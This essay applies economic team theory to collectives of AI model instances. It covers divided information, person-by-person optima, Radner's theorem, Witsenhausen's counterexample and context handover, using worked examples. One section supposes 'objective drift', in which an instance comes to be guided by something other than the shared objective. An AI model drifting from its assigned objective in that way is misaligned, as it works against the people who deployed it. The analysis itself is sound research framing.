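# Whether a Collective of AI Instances Keeps a Shared Objective When Each Sees Only Part of the Situation

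## One objective, many instances, divided information

A collective of AI instances is a set of running copies of an AI model that work on one assigned objective. Each instance has its own instructions, history and tools, and decides what to do next based on its context, which is everything it can read at that moment. Because their contexts differ, instances with the same objective can still work against each other. Economists have studied the general problem in firms and planned economies since the 1950s, under the name team theory.

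A compiler project at Anthropic shows the problem in software. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, by the researcher Nicholas Carlini, describes how he had sixteen instances write a compiler. InfoQ (2026) identifies the model as Claude Opus 4.6. Each instance worked in its own isolated container with its own copy of the code. When it finished a task, it pushed its changes to a shared repository, and a new session began in a fresh container with an empty context. No coordinating instance assigned work, questioned the others or combined their results. An instance claimed a task by writing a small text file into a shared folder, and if two claimed the same task, the version-control software forced the second to pick another. Instances could pass on what they learned only through the code, notes and progress files in the repository.

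This was enough for a long time, because the test suite held hundreds of independent tests and each instance took a different failing one. Then the instances began to compile the Linux kernel, which is a single enormous task. Every instance hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' changes, so sixteen instances were no more useful than one. Carlini kept the same model and goal but wrote a new test harness. It compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with the established compiler GCC, and the rest with the new compiler. Each instance then saw failures from a different set of files and had a different bug to fix. After two weeks, nearly 2,000 sessions and just under $20,000, the collective had written a 100,000-line compiler that could build a bootable kernel.

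Nothing in the episode suggests that any instance had adopted a different objective. After Carlini changed what each instance could see, they made progress again.

### Equal weights, unequal contexts

Instances of one model share their weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds to a given text. The weights contain what the model learned in training, but nothing about a bug that turned up this morning or a change that another instance made ten minutes ago and has not yet pushed. Two instances will respond alike to the same context, apart from the randomness in how models generate text, but sharing weights does not ensure that they see the same context.

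Agents given identical instructions also end up with different information. In a search for security flaws, Anthropic gave 45 agents the same prompt, a virtual machine each and a forum to coordinate on. Agents like these start with the same information, but it differs from their first commands onward because each agent reads the output of its own. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a property that teams of language models share with networks of computers: each agent keeps a local context, has only a partial view of the task and the team, and may act on outdated information.

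Builders of collectives in 2026 mostly choose between two arrangements, both described in Anthropic's documentation for its programming tool Claude Code. A coordinator can start sub-agents, each with its own context, and receive a result from each, or the instances can work as peers that message one another directly and share a task list. Carlini's sixteen instances were peers with a shared repository. The nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 that Anthropic put to work on alignment research were also peers, with separate workspaces, a shared forum and a common store for code. The researchers gave each copy a slightly different prompt so that the nine would not all pursue near-identical ideas. Mixtures of the two arrangements are common. The 45 security agents reviewed one another's findings as peers, and a separate arbiter made the final decisions. People can also be part of the structure. Anthropic's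 *Building effective human-agent teams* describes agents that share the daily maintenance of a codebase while people set the goals and review the output.

All these arrangements determine who reads what and when. In team theory, this is called the information structure, and there is a way to calculate how much it reduces the team's performance.

### Team theory

The economist Jacob Marschak opened the subject in the 1950s. His *Elements for a Theory of Teams* (1955) drew on the classical theory of the firm and the newer theories of statistical decisions, games and communication. The logistics branch of the US Office of Naval Research had encouraged such work. Roy Radner and Marschak circulated *Team Decision Problems*, a long paper, also in 1955, and Radner published it in 1962. Its central theorem gives conditions under which rules that no member can improve alone are also the best for the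 team. The two published their book *Economic Theory of Teams* in 1972.

Marschak was responding to a gap in the economics of planning. According to Arrow (1982), in *Team Theory and Decentralized Resource Allocation*, economists justified decentralization by the cost of moving information, since without that cost a planner could send every fact to one place and compute the best plan there. Yet the procedures they studied still ended with the fully optimal plan, as though the cost were almost nothing. Marschak instead assumed a fixed amount of communication in fixed channels and looked for the best rules within those limits.

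Radner (2018), in a dictionary entry, defines a team as decision makers who have common interests and beliefs but control different variables and may base their decisions on different information. The common interest separates team theory from game theory. In a game, each player has its own payoff and may gain by lying or withholding information, which nobody in a team can do, so the analyst has to ask which combinations of strategies are stable. Groves (1973), in *Incentives in Teams*, points out that standard team problems contain no incentive problem, and that an organization whose employees pursue their own pay is formally a game. Varaiya (1972), in *Trends in the Theory of Decision-Making in Large Systems*, notes that the theory also depends on all members assigning the same probabilities to the possible states of the world, and that it does not cover problems caused by differing expectations.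 Shared weights make that assumption easier to accept for instances of one model than for a group of people, though different instructions could make it false.

*Influence Diagrams for Team Decision Analysis* treats a team with common beliefs and preferences as one rational individual with imperfect recall, who makes a series of decisions and, at each one, lacks some of what they knew at the others. However well they reason, they may be unable to reach the result that perfect memory would allow. This alternative view of a team suits copies of one model rather well.

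The state of the world, x, is everything that affects the outcome and that the instances do not choose. Instance i observes yᵢ, a function of x that usually leaves most of x out. These functions together make up the information structure. Each instance has a decision rule gᵢ that maps its observation to its action, so aᵢ = gᵢ(yᵢ). The shared objective is a single payoff u(a, x), which depends on the state and on the list a of all the instances' actions. The team problem is to choose all the rules g₁, …, gₙ together, in advance, to maximize the expected payoff. The set of rules that does this is the team optimum.

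The problem is hard only because the rule gᵢ may use yᵢ and nothing else, a condition that Arrow calls informational feasibility. Without this restriction, the problem would be that of a single decision maker with n decisions to make. If instances can send messages, the rule for what to send is one more decision rule to choose. In this basic form, which Varaiya calls a static team, no instance's action affects what another observes. In a shared repository, one instance's actions do affect what others observe, and the theory has a harder, dynamic version for such cases.

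### Information loss and avoidable loss

Three averages are enough to divide up the shortfall of a collective. Let F be the expected payoff of one decision maker who observes x in full and chooses every action. Let T be the expected payoff at the team optimum, and A the expected payoff that the instances in fact achieve. Then

F − A = (F − T) + (T − A).

The first bracket is the information loss, which is the loss caused by dividing the facts as the information structure does. It cannot be negative, because a fully informed decision maker could always imitate the team's rules. The second bracket is the avoidable loss. It cannot be negative either, because T is by definition the best that any rules can do on the same observations. This still holds when a language model instance picks its actions partly by chance, because the instance is then mixing several rules, and a mixture averages no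 more than the best rule in it.

In Arrow's model, several managers each control one resource and know only their own supply. Combining one unit of every resource makes one unit of a joint product worth 1, and whatever a manager holds back goes to a separate use at a lower value. Arrow leaves the quantities open, so this example assumes two managers whose supplies are independent and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 48 units, with each unit held back worth a quarter. A planner who saw both supplies would commit the smaller of the two amounts from each side. Arrow proves that the best the managers can do without that information is to adopt a common ceiling, commit everything up to it and hold back the rest. With these numbers, the ceiling is 24 units.

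| Who decides, and how | Average payoff | Information loss | Avoidable loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner who sees both supplies | 20 | – | – |
| Managers, with the ceiling of 24 | 17 | 3 | 0 |
| Managers, committing everything | 16 | 3 | 1 |
| Managers, holding everything back | 12 | 3 | 5 |

Only a change in what the managers observe can recover the 3, however skilled or well-intentioned they are. Managers who commit everything may well have the right aim but a poor rule, and a better rule would require no new information.

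The boundary between the two losses moves with the information structure. If no channel connects two instances, what follows from their ignorance of each other is information loss. If a channel exists and an instance fails to use it, or leaves unopened a file that it could have read, the loss is avoidable. Carlini's kernel problem probably had some of each. One instance could have fixed the bug while the others kept off it, so the overwriting was avoidable. But every build showed all sixteen the same failure, which left fifteen of them without a kernel bug of their own to fix, and better rules would not have cured that. The new harness did, by giving them different observations. (It is a useful reminder that information can be too evenly spread as well as too thinly.)

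### Where objective drift comes in

Avoidable loss has several causes. An instance may reason badly, misread its context, or guess wrongly what the others will do. Another possible cause is objective drift, in which something other than the shared objective has come to guide the instance's choices. In Arrow's model, a manager who has come to care only about the separate use of its own resource will hold everything back, and if both managers do so, the average payoff falls to 12.

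The payoff alone is weak evidence for or against drift. Two managers who mistakenly believed that the joint product was worthless would also hold everything back, with their objective intact, and the average would again be 12. Drift can also occur without lowering the payoff. Arrow points out that when the separate uses are together worth at least as much as the joint product, holding everything back is the best rule anyway. A manager who had drifted would then act exactly as a faithful one does until the values changed. Better evidence comes from watching what an instance does after someone supplies the missing fact or corrects the faulty rule.

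The distinction also places the subject within research on multi-agent AI risks. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) sort failures by whether cooperation is desirable and whether the agents' objectives match. Miscoordination is failure to cooperate among agents with the same objective, conflict is failure to cooperate among agents with different objectives, and collusion is undesirable cooperation, as between competitors in a market. They think common objectives are most likely to arise where a single principal deploys several agents on one task, as in a collective.

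Models that share an aim can still fail to coordinate. In one experiment, researchers trained one model on American driving rules, under which drivers yield to an emergency vehicle by moving right, and another on Indian rules, under which they move left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

Hammond and colleagues measure miscoordination by how far agents fall short of the optimum, but they don't specify which optimum. The team optimum, the best that instances can do with divided information, seems the fairer standard, because a collective that reached it could still fall short of a fully informed decision maker. By that standard, miscoordination is avoidable loss among instances that still share an objective. If an instance has drifted, the objectives differ and the failure counts as conflict. The distinction matters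 a lot in practice, because Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as models get better at communicating and reasoning about one another, but warn that greater capability may make conflict worse.

### The all-facts comparison

Experimenters seldom know F or T, so they usually compare the collective's score with that of a single instance given all the facts instead. *TeamGym* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), for example, found that success rates were 22.9 percentage points lower on average when the decisive facts were split among a team than when one model received them all.

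Such a gap is a poor measure of the loss caused by divided information, for two reasons. First, if the channels can carry every fact to whoever decides, T equals F by definition, so the information loss is zero and the entire gap is avoidable. Second, the lone instance makes mistakes of its own, so its score S is at or below F, and the comparison measures S − A rather than the full shortfall, F − A.

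The second problem is that the two runs differ in more than how information is distributed. Park and colleagues acknowledge that moving from one model to a team changes who holds each fact, replaces a single model call with an interaction, and leaves the final decision to a decision maker that depends on what the team communicates. Roles also change. An instance that only had to answer a question may now have to decide whom to ask and how to phrase the request, and it may do this poorly even if it answers questions well. Context length can change in either direction. A coordinator may have to read a long transcript where the lone instance read four short facts. On a large codebase, the lone instance has more to read, possibly more than its context can hold, and the resulting drop in its score makes the collective look better than it should.

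The comparison is still useful. A large gap shows that something went wrong between the facts and the decision, and if the same model can solve the problem alone, the gap isn't due to inability. Working out how much of the gap better rules could recover requires T, which is hard to obtain. Varaiya observed in 1972 that computing the best rules for a team takes considerably more work than computing them for one decision maker. Nobody can compute them for a project the size of a compiler, but for a problem with two instances and a handful of states it takes a few lines of arithmetic.

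## The best each instance can do with what it sees

The simplest case has two instances, two options and nothing to observe. Suppose two instances are each writing half of a program, and each must choose data format A or B without seeing the other's choice. The shared payoff is 1 if both choose A, 2 if both choose B, and 0 if they differ, because the halves then don't fit together. The team optimum is for both to choose B. But suppose each instance's rule is to choose A. Taking the second's choice as fixed, the first would get 1 by staying with A and 0 by switching to B, so it stays. The second stays for the same reason.

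A set of decision rules that no single instance can improve by changing its own rule alone is a person-by-person optimum. Every team optimum is one, since otherwise some instance could improve on the best. The reverse doesn't hold, as the two instances at A show. (In game theory, the same condition defines a Nash equilibrium.)

The instances have every fact that a fully informed decision maker would have, so there is no information loss, and the whole shortfall of 1 is avoidable loss. Yet neither instance has drifted, and neither has reasoned badly given what it expects of the other. An instance does better with B if it thinks the probability that the other will choose B is above one third, so the pair stays at A only if each is fairly confident that the other will choose A. That confidence might come just from an old file that both have read.

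### Improving one rule at a time

The usual way to find a good rule for a single decision maker is to pick the best action for each possible observation in turn. The control theorist Mahajan (2024), in *The common-information approach to multi-agent teams*, points out that using this method on one team member while the others' rules stay fixed leads only to a person-by-person optimum. A developer who tunes one agent's prompt at a time risks the same result. Changing several rules together can avoid this. *Team Theory and Person-by-Person Optimization with Binary Decisions* (2012) extends the method to groups of members who choose jointly. In the format game, a group of two is enough, as is a line in the shared instructions telling everyone to use B.

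Arrow's two managers, who can each commit or hold back up to 48 units, have the same difficulty on a larger scale. If one commits nothing, the other's units can't make any joint product, so the other manager should hold everything back too. Both holding everything back is therefore a person-by-person optimum, even when they know exactly what the joint product is worth.

There are many other person-by-person optima. If one manager commits everything up to some ceiling, the other should match it unit by unit as long as the chance of finding a partner for the next unit is above a quarter, because a unit held back is worth a quarter. That holds up to 36 units, so every common ceiling from 0 to 36 is a person-by-person optimum. The average payoff rises from 12 at a ceiling of 0 to 17 at 24, then falls to 16.5 at 36. Committing everything averages 16 and is not stable, because either manager could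 improve the payoff alone by stopping at 36.

A common objective doesn't remove such traps, but it can make them easier to leave. In a game from *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), two agents each choose whether to query or act locally. Each gets 0.55 if both query and 0.35 if both act locally. If only one queries, it gets −0.10 and its partner gets 0.50. Both matching outcomes are stable. An agent that cares only about its own payoff should query only if it is more than 90 percent sure that the other will. If both agents cared about the sum of their payoffs, that threshold would fall to 30 percent.

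Pairs of identical models can often find the better outcome without talking. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen models by having copies of each play one-shot games without communicating. Each copy was told only that its counterparts ran the same model. The paper scores the best joint outcome 1 and the worst symmetric equilibrium 0. In the format game's worst symmetric equilibrium, both instances choose at random, picking A two-thirds of the time, and their average payoff is 2/3. If both chose A, they would score 0.25 on this scale.

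Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1.00 in five of the seven types of two-player game. Sinishaw and colleagues told each copy to maximize its own reward, so only the games in which both players gain by matching resemble a team problem. In the plain coordination game, even some small open-weight models did nearly as well as the frontier ones. Larger groups did much worse. With four to six agents in two teams and two actions to choose from, the best score in the coordination game was 0.13, and most models fell below 0. The researchers left the two frontier models out of the team games because of the cost, so the result may be weak evidence about the strongest systems.

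### Radner's theorem

Radner's theorem of 1962 gives conditions under which these traps cannot occur. It applies when the instances can vary their actions continuously, no instance's action affects what another observes, and the payoff in every state of the world is a smooth, concave function of all the actions together. Concave means that the payoff halfway between any two combinations of actions is at least the average of their payoffs. Given these conditions, and technical ones that keep expected payoffs finite, every person-by-person optimum is a team optimum.

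To see why, start at a person-by-person optimum and move in a straight line toward any other set of rules, shifting every instance's action the same fraction of the way. Because the payoff is smooth, its initial rate of change is the sum of the rates that each instance's shift would produce alone. None of these rates can be positive, because an instance with a positive rate could have raised the payoff by itself. A concave function that doesn't rise at the start of a straight path can't rise later along it, so the other set of rules is no better.

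The format game doesn't meet the conditions because there is no option halfway between A and B. Letting the instances choose at random makes the payoff smooth but not concave. If they choose A with probabilities p and q, the expected payoff is pq + 2(1 − p)(1 − q). As p and q fall together from 1 to 0, this drops from 1 to 2/3 and then rises to 2, which a concave function can't do. Arrow's managers have a payoff that is concave but not smooth. The joint product depends on the smaller of two amounts, so the payoff has a kink where the two are equal. At a low common ceiling, neither manager gains by committing more alone, although both would gain by doing so together.

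In *Optimal Solutions to Infinite-Player Stochastic Teams and Mean-Field Teams*, Sanjari and Yüksel (2018) state the theorem and a later version by Krainak and colleagues, which relaxes a finiteness condition that had ruled out some applications. If the payoff is strictly concave, meaning that a plan halfway between two others always has a higher payoff than the average of the two, the optimum is also unique. With infinitely many members and a payoff averaged over all of them, a change by any one member doesn't change the average, so person-by-person optimality is a very weak condition. But for a large class of teams with interchangeable members and a concave payoff, Sanjari and Yüksel prove that giving everyone the same rule doesn't lower the best achievable payoff, which is convenient if the members are copies of one model.

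The theorem probably covers only a small part of what language-model instances do. Many of their decisions are discrete, such as which file to edit, which library to use or whether to ask a question. For these decisions, an arrangement that no instance can improve alone may still be a poor one. The theorem is most useful for numerical choices, where it can replace a search over all possible rules with a short calculation.

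### Two targets and a mismatch

Suppose now that each of two instances writes one module and must choose a numerical setting for it, such as how many records to send at a time. The setting that would suit the first module is t₁, and the one that would suit the second is t₂, both measured as departures from a default of 0. The modules also work badly together if their settings differ. With a₁ and a₂ for the settings that the instances choose, the collective's loss is

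L = (a₁ − t₁)² + (a₂ − t₂)² + (a₁ − a₂)².

The shared objective is to minimize the average of L, so the payoff is −L, which is smooth and strictly concave. The targets are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Instance 1 sees only t₁, and instance 2 sees only t₂.

A decision maker who saw both targets would set each action halfway between its own target and the other action: a₁ = (t₁ + a₂)/2 and a₂ = (t₂ + a₁)/2. Solving these equations gives a₁ = (2t₁ + t₂)/3 and a₂ = (t₁ + 2t₂)/3. Each of the three terms of L then equals (t₁ − t₂)²/9, so the total is (t₁ − t₂)²/3. The difference between the targets has variance 2, so the expected loss is 2/3.

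Instance 1 can't use that rule because it doesn't know t₂. The best it can do is to put its expectation of a₂ in place of a₂ itself:

a₁ = (t₁ + E[a₂ | t₁])/2.

Since t₁ carries no information about t₂, the expectation of a₂ is the same number, m₂, for every t₁. If m₁ is the average of a₁, averaging both instances' equations gives m₁ = m₂/2 and m₂ = m₁/2, so both averages must be 0. The equations then reduce to a₁ = t₁/2 and a₂ = t₂/2. This is the only person-by-person optimum, and by Radner's theorem it is the team optimum among all rules.

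| Rules | Missing own targets | Mismatch | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One decision maker who sees both targets | 4/9 | 2/9 | 2/3 |
| Each instance goes halfway to its target | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Each instance matches its own target | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Both stay at the default | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The information loss is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. If each instance matches its own target, the collective loses a further 1 and does no better than if neither had looked at its target. No instance in the third row has a selfish aim; each is working carefully on its own module. Each also already sees everything the better rule requires, so they can avoid the further loss of 1 without communicating. A message between them could recover some of the remaining 1/3.

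They can also make this change one at a time, which the two instances at format A could not. If only the first instance changes from t₁ to t₁/2, the expected loss drops from 2 to 1.5. When the second follows, the loss drops to 1.

### Why the rules are linear

The best rule in the example is linear, so an instance with twice the target makes twice the move. This was easy to prove because the observations were independent, but linear rules can also be optimal when the observations are related. This holds if the payoff is quadratic (built from squares and products of the actions and unknowns, as here) and all the uncertain quantities follow a joint Gaussian distribution, the many-variable form of the bell curve. An instance's best action is then a linear function of what it expects about the state and the others' actions, because the payoff is quadratic. Because the variables are Gaussian,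 the expected value of one is a linear function of the observed value of another. So if every other instance follows a linear rule, the best response is also linear.

Suppose, for example, that the two targets are Gaussian with correlation ρ. Then instance 1 expects t₂ to be ρt₁. If instance 2 follows the rule a₂ = bt₂, instance 1 should choose (t₁ + ρbt₁)/2. If both use the same b, then b = (1 + ρb)/2, so b = 1/(2 − ρ). When ρ = 0, this is the halfway rule. When the targets tend to agree, each instance can move further towards its own target, because the other is likely to move the same way.

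Groves and Radner (1972), in *Allocation of Resources in a Team*, used this kind of shortcut for managers who allocate scarce resources among enterprises. They assumed linear rules, substituted them into the conditions for an optimum and solved for the coefficients. Because those conditions have only one solution, linear rules that satisfy them must be optimal. Their quadratic theorem also implies that each optimal action has the same average under every information structure, although better information changes how the action varies with circumstances. In the example, the average is 0 whether an instance sees one target or both.

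### When divided information is cheap and when it is costly

Dividing the information among instances doesn't reduce the best possible payoff when the payoff is a sum of separate parts, one for each instance, and each instance sees everything its own part depends on. Without the mismatch term, each instance in the example could match its target, and the loss would be 0. The early stage of Carlini's compiler project was close to this, with a different failing test for each instance. A payoff that is a sum isn't enough by itself, because if the first instance had to match t₂ and the second t₁, the payoff would still be a sum, but neither would know its target.

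*Influence Diagrams for Team Decision Analysis* retells a shipyard problem by Marschak and Radner that shows how separate decisions become linked. Two sales managers each receive an offer for a ship, and each must accept or reject it without knowing the other's offer. The firm has one efficient dock and one less efficient one. A price worth accepting for a single ship may be too low if the other manager also sells, because the firm would then have to use the less efficient dock as well. If the docks were equally efficient, the managers could decide separately without any loss to the firm.

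Links between the parts are harmless if each instance can work out its share of the best joint choice from what it already sees. Seeing every fact would be enough, but an instance often needs less. In the example, instance 1 needs only the value of 2t₁ + t₂. If the targets are always equal or always opposite, each instance can work out the other's target from its own, so the information loss is 0.

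To see what stronger interaction does, we multiply the mismatch term by a weight k and make the targets independent again. The best rule becomes aᵢ = tᵢ/(1 + k). The expected loss is 2k/(1 + 2k) with full information, 2k/(1 + k) at the team optimum, and 2k if each instance matches its own target.

| Weight on mismatch | Full information | Team optimum | Information loss | Each matches its own target |
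|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 1.82 | 0.87 | 20.00 |

The information loss grows with the weight but never reaches 1, while the loss from the naive rule grows without limit. At a weight of 10, two instances that ignored their targets and stayed at the default would lose 2, a tenth of what they would lose by each perfecting its own module. In this example, then, tight coupling does the most harm when the instances follow a bad rule. The information loss also depends on how the observations are correlated. At a weight of 1, it is 2(1 − ρ²)/(3(2 − ρ)), which is 1/3 for independent targets. It peaks at about 0.36 when the correlation is near 0.27, so independence is almost the worst case.

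Evidence on language-model teams roughly fits this. According to Mieczkowski and colleagues, teams tend to gain on work that divides into parallel parts but can do worse than a single agent on sequential or tightly coupled work, because of communication overhead and coordination errors. Teams could in principle avoid coordination errors, so poor results on coupled tasks don't show that divided information makes those tasks hard for teams.

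### The team optimum as a yardstick

One objection is that an instance of a language model responds to the text in its context in ways that training has set. It doesn't calculate another instance's expected action and halve the distance to its target. Park and colleagues note that the classical theory largely assumes someone can compute the whole set of rules before anyone acts, whereas they themselves have to measure what language models do and train them to do better.

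Computing the rules is often infeasible as well. *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* cites a proof by Tsitsiklis and Athans that the general problem is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that stays fast as such problems grow. For example, one decision maker with eight possible observations and two actions has sixteen cases to check, because each observation is a separate problem. Two team members with eight observations and two actions each have 2⁸ × 2⁸ = 65,536 pairs of rules, and how good one member's action is depends on the other's whole rule.

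Shared knowledge can shrink the search considerably. Mahajan describes a case in which both members know part of each other's observation. This shared part takes four values, and each member's private part takes only two. The members can then find the best pair of rules separately for each shared value, checking 4 × 2² × 2² = 64 pairs in total. Instances that start from the same instructions have a lot of such common knowledge.

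The team optimum depends only on the payoff, the probabilities and the information structure, so it sets a limit for language models as much as for people. The objection would be decisive only if the theory were meant to describe how instances think. Groves and Radner imagined a systems engineer, not managers solving equations on the job. The engineer programs a set of computers, with limited channels between them, to get the most out of the whole system. For a collective, the developer who writes the instructions or trains the model is in the engineer's position.

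A developer can put bounds on the avoidable loss without solving the team problem. If a change of rules improves the result with the same observations and channels, at least that much of the earlier loss was avoidable. Suppose the two module-writing instances have an expected loss of 2, and it falls to 1.16 when they move 70 percent of the way to their targets. At least 0.84 of the loss was then avoidable. The full-information loss is 2/3, so no rules could have saved more than about 1.33, and the actual avoidable loss is 1.

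These bounds describe what some set of rules could achieve, which may be more than anyone currently knows how to train or prompt a model to do. This limits their use to a developer choosing between a better prompt and a new channel, because even when better rules could in theory avoid a loss, it may still be easier to remove it by showing the instances more.

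## When one instance's work changes what another sees

The worked examples so far were static, meaning that no instance's action could change what another observed. In a dynamic team, one instance may edit a file that another reads. Instance 2's observation then depends on both the state x and instance 1's action a₁, so instance 1's rule partly determines what instance 2 can learn. The action both carries out part of the task and sends instance 2 a signal, even if no one planned it.

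The signal can be useful. In the two-module example, suppose instance 1 chooses its setting first and saves it in a file that instance 2 reads before choosing. Instance 2 should then go halfway between its target and the setting it reads, a₂ = (t₂ + a₁)/2, which makes the loss from its own miss and the mismatch (a₁ − t₂)²/2 in total. Instance 1 doesn't know t₂, so its expected loss is (a₁ − t₁)² + (a₁² + 1)/2, which is smallest at a₁ = 2t₁/3. The overall expected loss falls from 1 to 5/6, and the information loss from 1/3 to 1/6. Instance 1 can move further towards its target because it knows that instance 2 will adjust.

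Here instance 2 reads the setting exactly. Its best choice depends only on a₁ and t₂, so also knowing t₁ would not help it. The problem becomes much harder when instance 2 sees instance 1's work imperfectly, as it might when it reads a summary or part of a long file.

### Witsenhausen's counterexample

In the 1960s, some control theorists conjectured that nonlinear rules never do better than linear ones if the system is linear, the cost quadratic and the noise Gaussian. *A Counterexample in Stochastic Optimum Control* (Witsenhausen, 1968) disproved this with a problem that has only two decisions.

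The starting state x₀ is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The first controller sees it exactly and adds u₁, which gives x₁ = x₀ + u₁. The second sees only y = x₁ + v, where v is Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1, and subtracts u₂, which leaves x₂ = x₁ − u₂. Together they try to minimize the average of

k²u₁² + x₂².

The first controller therefore sees perfectly but pays to act, and the second acts for free but sees poorly.

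The standard test case sets σ = 5 and k = 0.2. If the first controller does nothing, the second has to estimate the state from its noisy reading, and the expected cost is 0.962. If the first cancels x₀ entirely, the second has nothing to do, but the first's effort brings the expected cost to 1. Linear rules hardly improve on doing nothing. The best have an expected cost of 0.96, according to Zhu and Başar's *A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling* (2026). Two pairs of linear rules achieve this, one in which the first controller removes about 4 percent of x₀ and one in which it removes about 96 percent.

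Witsenhausen's own rule has the first controller move the state to +5 if x₀ is positive and to −5 if it is negative. The second controller then only has to tell which of the two values it is looking at. They are ten standard deviations of the noise apart, so it is almost never wrong. Lu and Li (2026), in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, put the cost at 0.40425, nearly all of it from the first controller's effort. A linear rule can only stretch or shrink the range of possible states, so it can't gather them into a few values that are easy to tell apart.

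Zhu and Başar show that changing the two values from ±5 to ±4 brings the cost below 0.3742, because the moves are shorter on average and the second controller still rarely confuses the values. Adding levels lowers the cost further by giving each starting state a closer level to move to, until the levels are so close together that noise makes them hard to tell apart. *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure* (2025) reached its lowest cost, 0.1712, with seven steps. An algorithm from 2017 beat a 2001 solution that, according to Ho's *Review of the Witsenhausen Problem* (2008), was believed to be impossible to improve on. Tseng got 0.166897 in *A Generic Solver for Unconstrained Control Problems with Integral Functional Objectives* (2019) and described the result as very close to the 2017 record.

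| Rules in the standard case | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| First controller cancels x₀ | 1 |
| First controller does nothing | 0.962 |
| Best linear rules | 0.960 |
| Witsenhausen's two levels, ±5 | 0.404 |
| Best rules known | 0.167 |
| Second controller also knows x₀ | 0 |

The last row is the full-information benchmark. If the second controller knew x₀, the first could stay idle and the second could remove the state exactly. The information loss is therefore at most 0.167, and it is above zero because Witsenhausen also proved a positive lower bound on the cost. The best linear rules lose 0.96, of which at least 0.79 is avoidable without adding a channel or improving a sensor.

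### Signals need an agreed code

The best linear pair is a person-by-person optimum. If only the first controller switches to the two levels, while the second keeps scaling its reading by about 0.96, the cost rises from 0.96 to about 1.37. If only the second switches, the cost rises to about 9.7. The controllers have to change together, just as the two instances stuck on data format A had to.

Radner's theorem rules out points where small adjustments stop helping but better rules exist, but only when the observations are fixed. Here, the quantity being minimized is convex in the actions, but not in the rules once one controller's rule affects what the other sees. Witsenhausen identifies this as the difficulty, and his computer experiments suggested a large, possibly infinite, number of such points.

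Under the two-level rule, the first controller pushes x₀ further from zero whenever it lies between −5 and 5, which happens in about 68 percent of cases, although the aim is to end at zero. A reviewer who judged that step alone would probably call it a mistake or suspect objective drift. An instance that has to leave a function half finished faces a similar choice. A version that returns plausible values may be closer to working, but one that stops with a clear error is easier for the next instance to interpret.

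Lu and Li worked out exactly when signalling through actions helps. If σ is at most half the standard deviation of the noise, linear rules are optimal however small the penalty on the first controller's effort. Above that, they are optimal only if k is large enough. By the paper's formula, the threshold at σ = 5 is about 1.98, roughly ten times the standard value of k. Where linear rules are not optimal, Lu and Li prove that no optimal rule for the first controller can be built from finitely many pieces of polynomial, exponential and logarithmic formulas. A simple formula could still come very close to the optimum.

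### Handing over work with its reasons

*Team Decision Theory and Information Structures in Optimal Control Problems* (Ho and Chu, 1972) gives a condition that removes the difficulty. An information structure is partially nested if, whenever one member's action affects what another observes, the second member also knows everything the first knew when it acted. Under this condition, linear rules are again optimal for linear systems with quadratic costs and Gaussian noise.

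This holds because the members agree on their rules in advance, so a member who knows what an earlier member knew can work out what that member did. It can then subtract the effect of that action from its own observation, and what remains depends only on the state of the world. It learns nothing more from the action itself, so nobody has a reason to distort the work to send a signal. This turns the dynamic team into a static one, so Radner's theorem applies. Witsenhausen's problem fails the condition at its only link, because the first controller's action affects y but the second controller never learns x₀.

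The condition suggests that an instance that changes something another instance will read should also pass on what it knew when it made the change. In a codebase, that might be the output of a failing test, a constraint the user mentioned, or the result of an approach that didn't work. A description of the change adds little if the next instance can read the change itself. The same rule applies when an instance resumes its own task after losing its context.

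The condition is partial because it requires sharing only where one instance's work influences another's. This influence can be indirect. If a second instance builds on the first one's work and a third builds on the result, the third needs to know what both of the others knew.

Zhu and Başar show that simple rules can do badly along such a chain when no controller hands anything over to the next. Each controller after the first sees only a noisy version of the state that its predecessor left. With three controllers, the standard parameters and linear rules, the best solution they found scores 0.90, where lower is better. Leaving everything to the last controller scores 0.96, and full handover scores 0. The 0.90 solution requires the middle controller to pick up the first one's signal and pass it on. Its small advantage depends on the variance of the starting state staying near the standard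 value of 25. Below about 22 or above about 28, a solution that leaves the middle controller almost idle does better.

Meeting the condition exactly would mean copying the author's whole context, which may be too long for the reader to use. The author can leave out facts that don't affect the reader's choices, such as t₁ in the two-module example, but has to guess which those are. Language models also don't satisfy the assumption about known rules. Nobody can work out exactly what an instance did from what it knew, partly because its output is random, so the next instance needs to see the work as well as the reasons. When choices are discrete, even a full handover leaves person-by-person traps such as the one with the data formats.

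### Planning over many steps

The number of possible rules grows fast as steps are added. Suppose two instances each get one yes-or-no observation per step and then choose between two actions. Over five steps, each instance has 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 62 possible histories it might have to act on. That gives 2⁶² possible rules for each instance and about 2 × 10³⁷ pairs of rules.

A single decision maker with perfect memory can avoid most of this work by condensing everything it has seen into probabilities for the current state and planning backwards from the last step. Mahajan explains that this fails for a team because it leads to an infinite regress. The first instance has to estimate both the state and what the second has seen. But the second acts on its own estimate of the first one's beliefs, so the first has to estimate that too, and so on.

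Mahajan notes that the general problem of finding the best rules for a finite number of steps, with finitely many states, observations and actions, is in NEXP, the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time. Bernstein and colleagues proved in 2002 that, with two or more controllers, the problem is as hard as any in that class. No method can therefore solve every case in a time that grows only as a power of the problem's size. For NP-hard problems, such as the team problem with a single round of decisions, the absence of a fast method is widely believed but unproven.

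The theorem is about exact solutions in the worst case. It means that a developer can't expect a general procedure that is both fast and always optimal, and it provides no guarantee of coming close to optimal in every case. It doesn't show that the problems a collective faces are typically among the hard ones, or that approximate methods must do badly on them.

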